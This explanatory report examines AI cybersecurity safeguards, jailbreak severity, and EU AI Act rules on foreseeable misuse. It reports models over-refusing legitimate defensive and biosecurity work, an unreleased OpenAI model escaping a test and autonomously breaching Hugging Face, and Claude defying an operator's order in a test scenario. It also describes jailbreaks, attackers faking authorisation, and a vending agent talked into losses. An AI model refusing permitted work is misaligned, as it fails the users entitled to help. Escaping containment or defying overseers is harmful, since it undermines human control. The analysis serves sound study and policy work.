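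Better checks would not have solved the original problem, because nationality is poor evidence of whether someone is authorised to test a server. They would have blocked a foreign tester with a signed contract and allowed an American criminal hacker. Nationality is more relevant if the main fear is espionage by other states, though a spy could still use a stolen API key.

The order also covered only two models. If Anthropic's comparison is right, people could have found the same flaws with Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model throughout the 18 days of controls. But shutting down Fable prevented anyone from using the bypass to reach the model's more dangerous abilities, if the technique could have been extended that far. The size of that benefit depends on the point the two sides disputed.

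### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In an early draft, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
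- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic labels informational, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is assigned level 0. Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

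Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have received a high score for capability gain because it would have given attackers something new. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

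By this standard, the Amazon bypass would probably be level 0 if Anthropic's account of it is correct. The scale would then have given the government a reason to leave Fable online. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to repair first, but Anthropic wrote the draft, and its central axis matches the argument Anthropic had just made in its own defence.

Measuring each jailbreak against existing tools can also miss the combined effect of several releases. Suppose five developers, one after another, release models that can be jailbroken to find a certain kind of flaw. Jailbreaking the first model gives attackers a new ability, but jailbreaking the fifth adds almost nothing because the other four already offer it. The fifth developer can correctly say that its model made little difference, even though the five releases together have made the ability common. A government concerned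 with total harm would need to assess all the releases together.

The scale also covers only jailbreaks, so it has no level for cases where a model works as intended but the user lies about their authority, as attackers did in the Talos logs.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. For security work, the most important change was that the model was now allowed to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The Amazon researchers had mostly got this kind of help from Fable in June, and less than three months later Anthropic offered it to all users. Writing exploits remained off limits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the safeguards also continued to redirect penetration testing and searches for flaws in binaries, the compiled programs that computers run.

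Having the source code may be rough evidence that a user is authorized to work on the software. A company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. This evidence is far from conclusive, since anyone can download open-source code, and proprietary code can be stolen. Still, this rule relies on something the classifiers can detect, unlike a claim of permission, which they can't verify.

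Anthropic says that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this improvement comes from changing the rules. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, including 40 times when someone was looking for flaws in source code. Allowing such searches would remove those 40 interventions without making the classifiers any better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

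In the technical report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses "false positive" for uses that the classifier is not intended to block, but it is intended to block authorised penetration tests. The hired tester's request that goes to Opus 4.8 is therefore not a false positive, even though her work is legitimate, and the 60% reduction does not help her.

The same report says that Anthropic widened the safety margin again because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor. A wider margin would normally produce more false positives, so the reduction suggests that, besides the change in the rules, the classifiers became more accurate in some respects. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

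The safeguards probably also lower performance on other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the difference to cybersecurity filters affecting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic agrees that interventions probably lowered Fable's results. Some of the gap could be chance, because scores on a related benchmark have a standard error of about four points, but one would expect Fable to score lower when a weaker model takes over some of its work.

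Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. If this reduction and the 60% drop in interventions with Fable 5.1 were comparable, only about 16% of the original cybersecurity interventions would remain (0.4 × 0.4). The two figures cover different products, so the true share could be well above or below that. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. A count of blocks can't confirm this, because blocks also fall when a filter misses more attacks.

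Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers flag. The strongest models have moved further ahead of Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which is much newer than Opus 4.8, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. An authorised tester who uses Fable now runs into the filter less often in her other work, but when it does block her, the drop in capability is probably larger than it would have been in June.

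## Defenders refused help by AI safeguards

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. The commercial AI models its staff first turned to would not help them investigate. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of its servers. The intruder, an autonomous AI system, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken out of a test.

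Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face does not name the models, but the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

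The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials referenced in it, inside the company. The disclosure does not specify how much time the staff lost to the refusals.

If Fable's classifiers did block this work, the block was probably a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, since its published categories list analysing security logs as benign. The fallback to Opus would not have helped, since the staff had no success with that model either. Still, there was some reason for suspicion, because an attacker could submit the log of his own failed attack to find out what went wrong.

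Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

### The safety penalty

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the friction that arises when guardrails meant to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. When a model refuses to explain malware, the analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand. Talos argues that security teams have come to depend on hosted models and can't tolerate the resulting delay during an attack.

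In the blocking rule, the penalty is part of *C*, the harm from refusing an honest user, which varies with the moment. Suppose a refusal during a breach does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary day. In the earlier example with 5% malicious requests, blocking would then be justified only if helping one attacker did more than 190 times the harm of an ordinary refusal, instead of 19 times. A filter with no information about the breach applies the ordinary threshold.

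Talos proposes several ways to avoid the penalty. A security team can host a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and requires specialists most teams lack. It can rent capacity from a service that runs the customer's chosen model without extra filters, although dedicated capacity is often scarce. It can use a hosted model for most work and automatically send refused prompts to a model it controls, but it must then maintain two systems. Finally, companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, but they would have to agree on rules for it, and they would all be using it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

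Each of these moves the decision about what to allow from the provider to the defender's own organisation, which has much better evidence of authorisation because it knows who its analysts are and which servers it owns. Attackers can take over the decision in the same way, and they will not set any rules.

### How often models refuse defensive work

The most detailed measurements come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI. They studied 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the time, counting flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too generic to use.

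The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The pattern across tasks is more informative. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, 34.3% of those to analyse malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that models may still refuse when the logs are full of working exploit code.

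The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest, but they were responding to more than keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained a classifier on numerical representations of the prompts' meaning. It predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Another classifier, trained only on whether a prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation, scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused requests that were similar in meaning to harmful ones, which includes much defensive work.

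The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, for example with "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the statement, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that answers inconsistently will accept some refused prompts on a second attempt. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack terms and a claim of authorisation is even less reliable, because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts fell into this group.

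This finding is compatible with the Talos logs, in which attackers who claimed permission usually got help. Although the models refused somewhat more often when students truthfully claimed authorisation, they still helped in 78% of those conversations.

Newer models have refused defensive work in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half for harmless material. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 times and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89 times, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused. Opus declined to assess 71 of the 100 toxin stand-ins, the sequences that screening is meant to catch, but only 18 of the harmless ones.

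It can also be hard to tell whether the model or its provider is refusing. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of models and the software around them, counts refusals by the model and blocks by the provider together, because the user gets no help either way. Refusals differed between providers and between runs, so a defender who gets an answer in a rehearsal may not get one during an attack. Adding defences can also make a model refuse more safe prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that one defence, Self-Defend, could make Google's Gemma model refuse more than half of a set of safe prompts near the boundary with unsafe ones.

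### Whether attackers avoid the cost

Talos writes that the adversary "pays none of this penalty", and Campbell and colleagues also argue that the burden of refusals falls mainly on defenders. An attacker can lie, use a jailbreak or run an open-weight model with its safety training removed. A company's security staff usually have to follow their employer's policies and the provider's terms of service. They may also find out during an incident that a model will refuse their request, whereas an attacker can try several models before starting.

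*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology consultancy WWT, argues that blanket refusals reliably obstruct defenders but do little to stop determined attackers, and points out that the Hugging Face intruder never used a guarded commercial service. But according to Talos, the intruder had no guardrails because OpenAI had removed them for a test, so the breach shows little about how easily a criminal could avoid them. Successful attacks are also a biased sample, because nobody investigates a breach that a refusal prevented.

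Other evidence suggests that safeguards also hinder attackers somewhat. Many of the operations Anthropic disrupted relied on Claude, some through stolen keys, although open-weight models were available for free. Attackers would probably not go to that trouble if the free models worked as well for them. Some of the attackers in the Talos logs also met refusals or needed several attempts. Campbell and colleagues measured only defenders, so their study can't show how the two sides compare.

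Open-weight models are not necessarily permissive either. GLM-5 refused more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in a 2026 test of requests to break unjust rules, although Talos calls its successor, GLM-5.2, "unconstrained". The bigger difference may be that users can modify an open-weight model and run it without going through a provider. Defenders with enough hardware and skill can do this too.

The claim holds best for small organisations. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, so it could switch quickly, but a hospital or a school probably could not. A skilled attacker can get round a refusal far more easily than a hospital can, though it may be a real obstacle for an inexperienced one. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* quotes IBM engineer Jeff Crume, who expects developers always to be losing this battle but still thinks it is worth fighting.

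### Rules that do not deserve obedience

Campbell's students wanted to do something permitted. A refusal can also be wrong when the user openly intends to break a rule, if the rule is bad enough. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models take this into account. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round rules, which came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers and landlords. The cases were of five kinds:

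- The authority has no right to make the rule, perhaps because it seized power or is acting outside its jurisdiction.
- The rule itself is indefensible, for example because it requires discrimination or serves no purpose.
- The rule is reasonable, but officials enforce it unfairly, such as by applying it to past conduct.
- The rule is sound and fairly applied, but an emergency or another strong reason justifies an exception.
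- The rule is fair and nothing excuses breaking it. These cases served as the control group.

The researchers gave the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply gave usable help, without being told which model wrote it. The models helped in 24.6% of the cases where breaking the rule was justified and in 4.2% of the control cases. The table shows the share of requests that selected models helped with. The last column excludes requests that would have required dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system.

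| Model | Unjustified rule-breaking | Justified rule-breaking | Justified, no dangerous knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 38.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0% | 27.9% | 42.9% |
| GLM-5 | 3.3% | 26.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.0% | 14.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 0.0% | 9.7% | 18.8% |

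Grok-4 helped most, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished much more sharply between good and bad rules. Danger explains part of the refusals, since the models helped more when an answer required no dangerous knowledge, but they still refused 59.6% of the justified requests that required none.

When the models refused justified requests, they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed in 56.5% of cases. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and enforce it anyway. The figure probably overstates how often this happens, because it includes cases where a model considered the user's argument but agreed with the rule, and because the AI judge identified such discussion more often than human reviewers did.

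Some of the refusals also look reasonable. In one case, an emergency doctor wanted to keep a second set of patient records to avoid a rule requiring patients' immigration status to be reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, partly because duplicate records can lead to medication errors and missed allergies, a risk that would exist no matter how unjust the rule was.

The larger problem is that the test treats the user's story as true. The researchers kept only cases in which a careful reader could tell from the story alone that the rule did not deserve to be followed. In one case, a volunteer who leaves water for migrants in the desert wants to disable the tracker on his truck. A truck thief could tell the same story. A model that helped every user who gave a convincing account of injustice would do well on the test but be easy to deceive.

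MINT Research's *Blind Refusal finds models enforce unjust rules three times in four* quotes Lazar's broader conclusion that "much alignment work is about governing the users not steering the models". It also cites a similar complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who would prefer models to represent their users as a lawyer represents a client.

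### Safeguards that may turn models against users

Siméon Campos makes a more serious charge, that training against misuse can lead a model to act against the people it works for. Campos, who writes on the forum LessWrong as simeon_c (2026), made the charge there in November 2026 in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad …” Incident*. The full title adapts a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer disobeys an astronaut called Dave. Campos says an AI system gave his co-founder, Davidad, the equivalent of that reply.

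He starts from how hard developers train models to resist jailbreaks, which he describes as attempts at persuasion so persistent and sophisticated that no human could withstand them. He thinks this training leaves a model something like paranoid about anything close to the forbidden subjects, so that it treats an ordinary user as an enemy and may take drastic action. Developers would then face a trade-off between misuse and misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims that conflict with its user's.

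Campos proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that shut down an agent mid-task, while helping companies adopt AI for defence. For biology, he would keep the external classifiers but drop the training that changes the model's own values. He accepts that unskilled attackers would gain, but expects law-abiding companies to gain more. He calls for evidence before such a consequential decision and describes three experiments.

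The first test would give models prompts on subjects ranging from close to hacking to unrelated to it, and measure how often the models act against the user. Campos predicts that the rate will rise steeply for subjects close to hacking. Researchers outside the AI companies could run this test, and it is the best of the three for checking his central claim. If the behaviour were equally common on harmless subjects, cyber safeguards would be an unlikely cause.

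There is reason to doubt that they are the only cause. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic's researchers in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The dispute had nothing to do with hacking. The researchers constructed the scenario, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that a model can defy its operator on subjects far from those Campos has in mind.

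For the second experiment, OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved its models, then double the figure to approximate the share for all closed models. If the result exceeded 50%, Campos would remove the cyber safeguards trained into the models. This test could easily mislead, because incident records don't include the attacks that safeguards prevent. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with closed models, the safeguards stop 900, and open-weight models account for another 50 attacks. Closed models are then responsible for 100 of 150 attacks, or 67%, so Campos would remove the safeguards even though they had stopped 900 attempts.

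The third experiment would compare models with different amounts of safety training, each tested with filtering that ranges from none to very strict. Campos suspects that filters alone could make an agent paranoid, because triggering one ends that copy of the agent. But a filter added after training does not change the model itself, so it could have this effect only if the model had learned about such filters in training or could detect one during a task.

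Campos bases his case on one incident at his own organisation, and without a comparison he cannot show that the safeguards caused it. He presents the trade-off as a hypothesis and says the best policy probably lies between the extremes. Hugging Face, which had more direct reason to complain about cyber safeguards, did not ask providers to remove them.

### Starting broad and narrowing later

Developers can reply that a filter should start broad and narrow as they learn which blocks were mistaken. They can relax a filter within weeks but cannot take back an exploit that a model has already written. Anthropic took this approach with Fable's later versions.

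The approach makes most sense when a model's abilities are new and nobody knows how much harm it could do. It hurts defenders who need help before the filter improves. Developers also need to know which blocks were mistaken, and they often can't tell from the blocked request alone. Hugging Face reported its experience to the providers, but an analyst who switches to another model gives them no such report. *RefusalBench* (2026) notes that developers now compete by advertising fewer false refusals, and that no shared body of evidence supports their claims for scientific tasks.

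In 2025 OpenAI moved to safe partial answers, which are another way to keep safeguards from hindering defenders as much. A partial answer might have served Hugging Face nearly as well as a complete one, because its staff needed a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, which a model can provide without writing or improving an exploit.

Pattison and colleagues' results do not show whether the change has made OpenAI's models more useful in such cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of justified requests, the lowest range of any family. But the researchers counted a reply as help only if it let the user break the rule, so a safe alternative, such as advice on challenging the rule in court, counted as a refusal. Training a model to give partial answers is also no use if a separate filter blocks the request before the model can reply.

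## The EU AI Act and foreseeable misuse

AI companies write their own guardrails and can change them within weeks. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a slower and more public attempt to decide in advance which uses of AI are acceptable. It places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A provider rarely knows what each customer will do with its product, so the Act has to define which uses the provider is responsible for.

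### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, if a company sells camera software for counting shoppers, a shop manager who uses it to time one employee's breaks is misusing it in a way the company could easily have predicted.

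Under these definitions, a provider only has to predict, before the sale, what users in general are likely to do, whereas a safety classifier has to infer what a particular user wants.

The Act's rules depend on how AI is used. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for images to build facial recognition databases. Some bans apply only in certain settings. An employer may not use software that infers emotions from employees' faces, except for medical or safety reasons, but a market researcher may use the same software if it meets the rules for high-risk systems.

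High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include safety components of products such as surgical robots, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of a high-risk system throughout the system's lifetime, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

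Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how the provider describes its intended purpose. A company could sell a tool as a general writing assistant, even though teachers will obviously use it to grade exams, and argue that it doesn't have to assess the risks of grading.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes the excluded use. Grading would therefore be an intended purpose of the writing assistant unless the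 company clearly ruled it out, in which case it would be misuse.

### A ban that depends on consent

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An image generator usually can't verify consent, just as a chatbot can't verify a server owner's permission.

The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without significant technical modification. The preamble adds that a system meant for making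 intimate images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

This rule is comparatively easy to write because the output is recognisable and the missing fact is whether one person consented. Hacking is harder to regulate in the same way, partly because a client may permit it on some of its servers but not others.

### General-purpose models

Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Every provider must document its model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point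 operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

A common approximation for the training of a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and stays below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the presumption applies.

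A regulator can make this calculation without knowing who will use the model or why. In the blocking rule, training compute is a rough proxy for *H*, the harm from helping a misuser, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. It gives no information about *p*, the share of requests that come from misusers. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

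Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Unfair hiring decisions are not among these risks, so employers who use AI for recruitment need to consult the rules on high-risk systems.

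### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer buys a general office agent that reads email, edits documents and fills in spreadsheets. A manager with 300 applications for one job asks the agent to rank them, then interviews the top ten.

Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, which lists systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft guidelines, so the system is high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision.

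It is less clear who has to meet the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company takes them over if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Together with the draft guidelines, this means the answer depends on what the vendor wrote about the system's intended purpose before the manager used it.

| How the vendor presents the agent | Status when sold | Who has the provider's duties |
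|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no consistent limits | High-risk | The vendor |
| Terms of service exclude recruitment, but advertising shows it | High-risk | The vendor |
| All materials clearly exclude recruitment | Not high-risk | The employer, once the manager ranks applicants |

If the vendor has the provider's duties, the employer is only a deployer. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and inform applicants.

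If the employer becomes the provider, it must manage the risks, prepare technical documentation and assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, even though it did not build the product. The Omnibus requires the original vendor to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to exclude recruitment clearly, and an employer that uses the agent for recruitment anyway may find it practically impossible to comply. That result is reasonable if it stops the employer from using the agent for recruitment, but it may not, because the manager may never have read the exclusion.

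Lawyers can also dispute the table. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the Act as letting the user of a general-purpose system define its intended purpose, because the user determines the specific use. This reading would make employers responsible more often, but it fits poorly with Article 3, which refers to the use intended by the provider. The guidelines support the opposite reading, but they are still a draft and will not be binding even when final. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

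The text also does not make clear whether one manager's decision is enough to change the system's purpose. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority, and the manager may have ignored the organisation's policy. A court might treat one afternoon's ranking differently from a regular practice. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The high-risk duties for recruitment do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a manager who ranks applicants today triggers none of them, although data protection and employment discrimination laws still apply. After that date, the high-risk rules will generally cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Office agents receive new models and tools every few months, and the article does not specify which updates are significant. A new purpose might also count, because the original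 Act's preamble equates significant changes with substantial modifications, which include some changes of purpose, but the article refers only to design.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for regulated products. The table shows the main dates as of December 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
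|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement of those already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
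| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to many national authorities not being ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026. Without the standards, a provider has to work out for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate level of accuracy".

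### Which provisions fit agents

Most of the Act predates the wide use of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that lawmakers assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. But an agent can take on new tasks and tools after it is sold, and its behaviour depends on choices by the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the customer.

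Article 15's accuracy requirement fits agents badly because it presupposes a correct answer. A credit-scoring model predicts whether people will repay, and its provider can check those predictions. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, suits agents better, but Article 15 mostly associates it with technical faults and backup systems. The article's list of security threats covers attacks such as tampering with training data but omits harmful plans whose individual steps look innocent.

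Article 9 fits better because it requires providers to keep reviewing risks after release. However, it covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the article covers harms that emerge from an agent's real-world interactions.

They find the rules for general-purpose models the most useful against misuse. Under the code of practice, providers should test a model with the tools an agent would use, consider how malicious users might exploit it, and leave a safety margin for unlikely but severe harms. Providers can also release a model in stages or restrict access to it. But many of the other safeguards work best against a single harmful request, and access controls give a provider little influence over how approved customers build the model into their own agents.

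The deployer has much of that influence. In the recruitment example, the employer decides which folders the agent can open and whether it can send rejection letters. Yet Article 26 mainly requires deployers to follow instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this light treatment worrying, with good reason, because the deployer can restrict an agent's permissions without predicting every request.

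In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a later version, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate the limits of foresight, arguing that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods people used.

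The specific tricks were hard to predict, but it was easy to foresee that people would try to get things for free. How foreseeable a misuse is therefore depends on how precisely it is described. A provider that foresees only the general kind of misuse can still cap what the agent spends, which limits the loss from tricks nobody has thought of. A similar cap is harder to find for hiring, where each decision can do harm.

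### Why written rules leave gaps

Lawmakers would face some of these difficulties with any technology. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. General terms like "vehicle" have clear cases, but also doubtful ones that the rule's wording cannot settle. Hart called this feature of language "open texture".

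He gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot remove all such doubts. They don't know every combination of circumstances that will arise, and their aims are not fully settled. They don't have to weigh children's play against other visitors' peace until somebody brings a toy car to the park. The AI Act has had the same problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. Lawmakers then had to decide how much responsibility a company bears for a product not built for any particular use, and the office agent shows that they have not fully answered this.

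Bronwyn Howell makes a similar point about AI in an interview for AEI, a US think tank. She argues that regulators base their rules on technologies they have already seen, sometimes in a different environment, and that developers who have tested a model do not necessarily control who uses it later.

Instructions to an AI system have gaps too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each party should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because foreseeing every situation is impossible and writing down even the foreseeable ones is expensive.

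Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path and the reward does not account for vases, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker would walk round the vase without being told, because custom and law supply terms that the employer left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that can fill gaps in its objective in the same way.

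Language models have since learned many of these unwritten terms from human text. An agent asked to rank applicants may well have learned not to mark women down for taking maternity leave, even if the manager never mentions it. But an agent that has learned a norm can still lack the facts needed to apply it, such as whether a server's owner has agreed to a test.

### How the law deals with gaps

Lawmakers can leave a rule broad on purpose. The new ban on intimate images requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and its preamble ties adequacy partly to the state of the art, so the requirement can become stricter as the technology improves. A list of approved filters would be clearer but would soon be out of date. But with a broad standard, providers may learn what it required only after a regulator or court decides they failed to meet it.

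Lawmakers can also let the Commission update some of the details. It reviews the high-risk uses in Annex III every year and can add new ones through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. A new ban has to go through the full legislative process, and the one on intimate images began to apply 28 months after the Act came into force. Governments can act much faster, as the US did with its export controls on Claude Fable 5, but they then have less time to learn what effects a restriction will have.

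Liability applies after harm has occurred, so nobody has to list every misuse in advance. A court can ask whether a company should have prevented a particular injury, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for dangers that regulators missed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself, so a job applicant rejected because of discrimination would have to rely on employment law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

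Liability is weaker when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth €1 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the company can lose at most €1 billion, so its expected loss is only €1 million. It has too little reason to spend on prevention, and a judgment after a disaster will not compensate most victims. Duties before release are easier to justify for this kind of harm, even if they are imprecise. Liability also does little to deter attackers nobody can identify.

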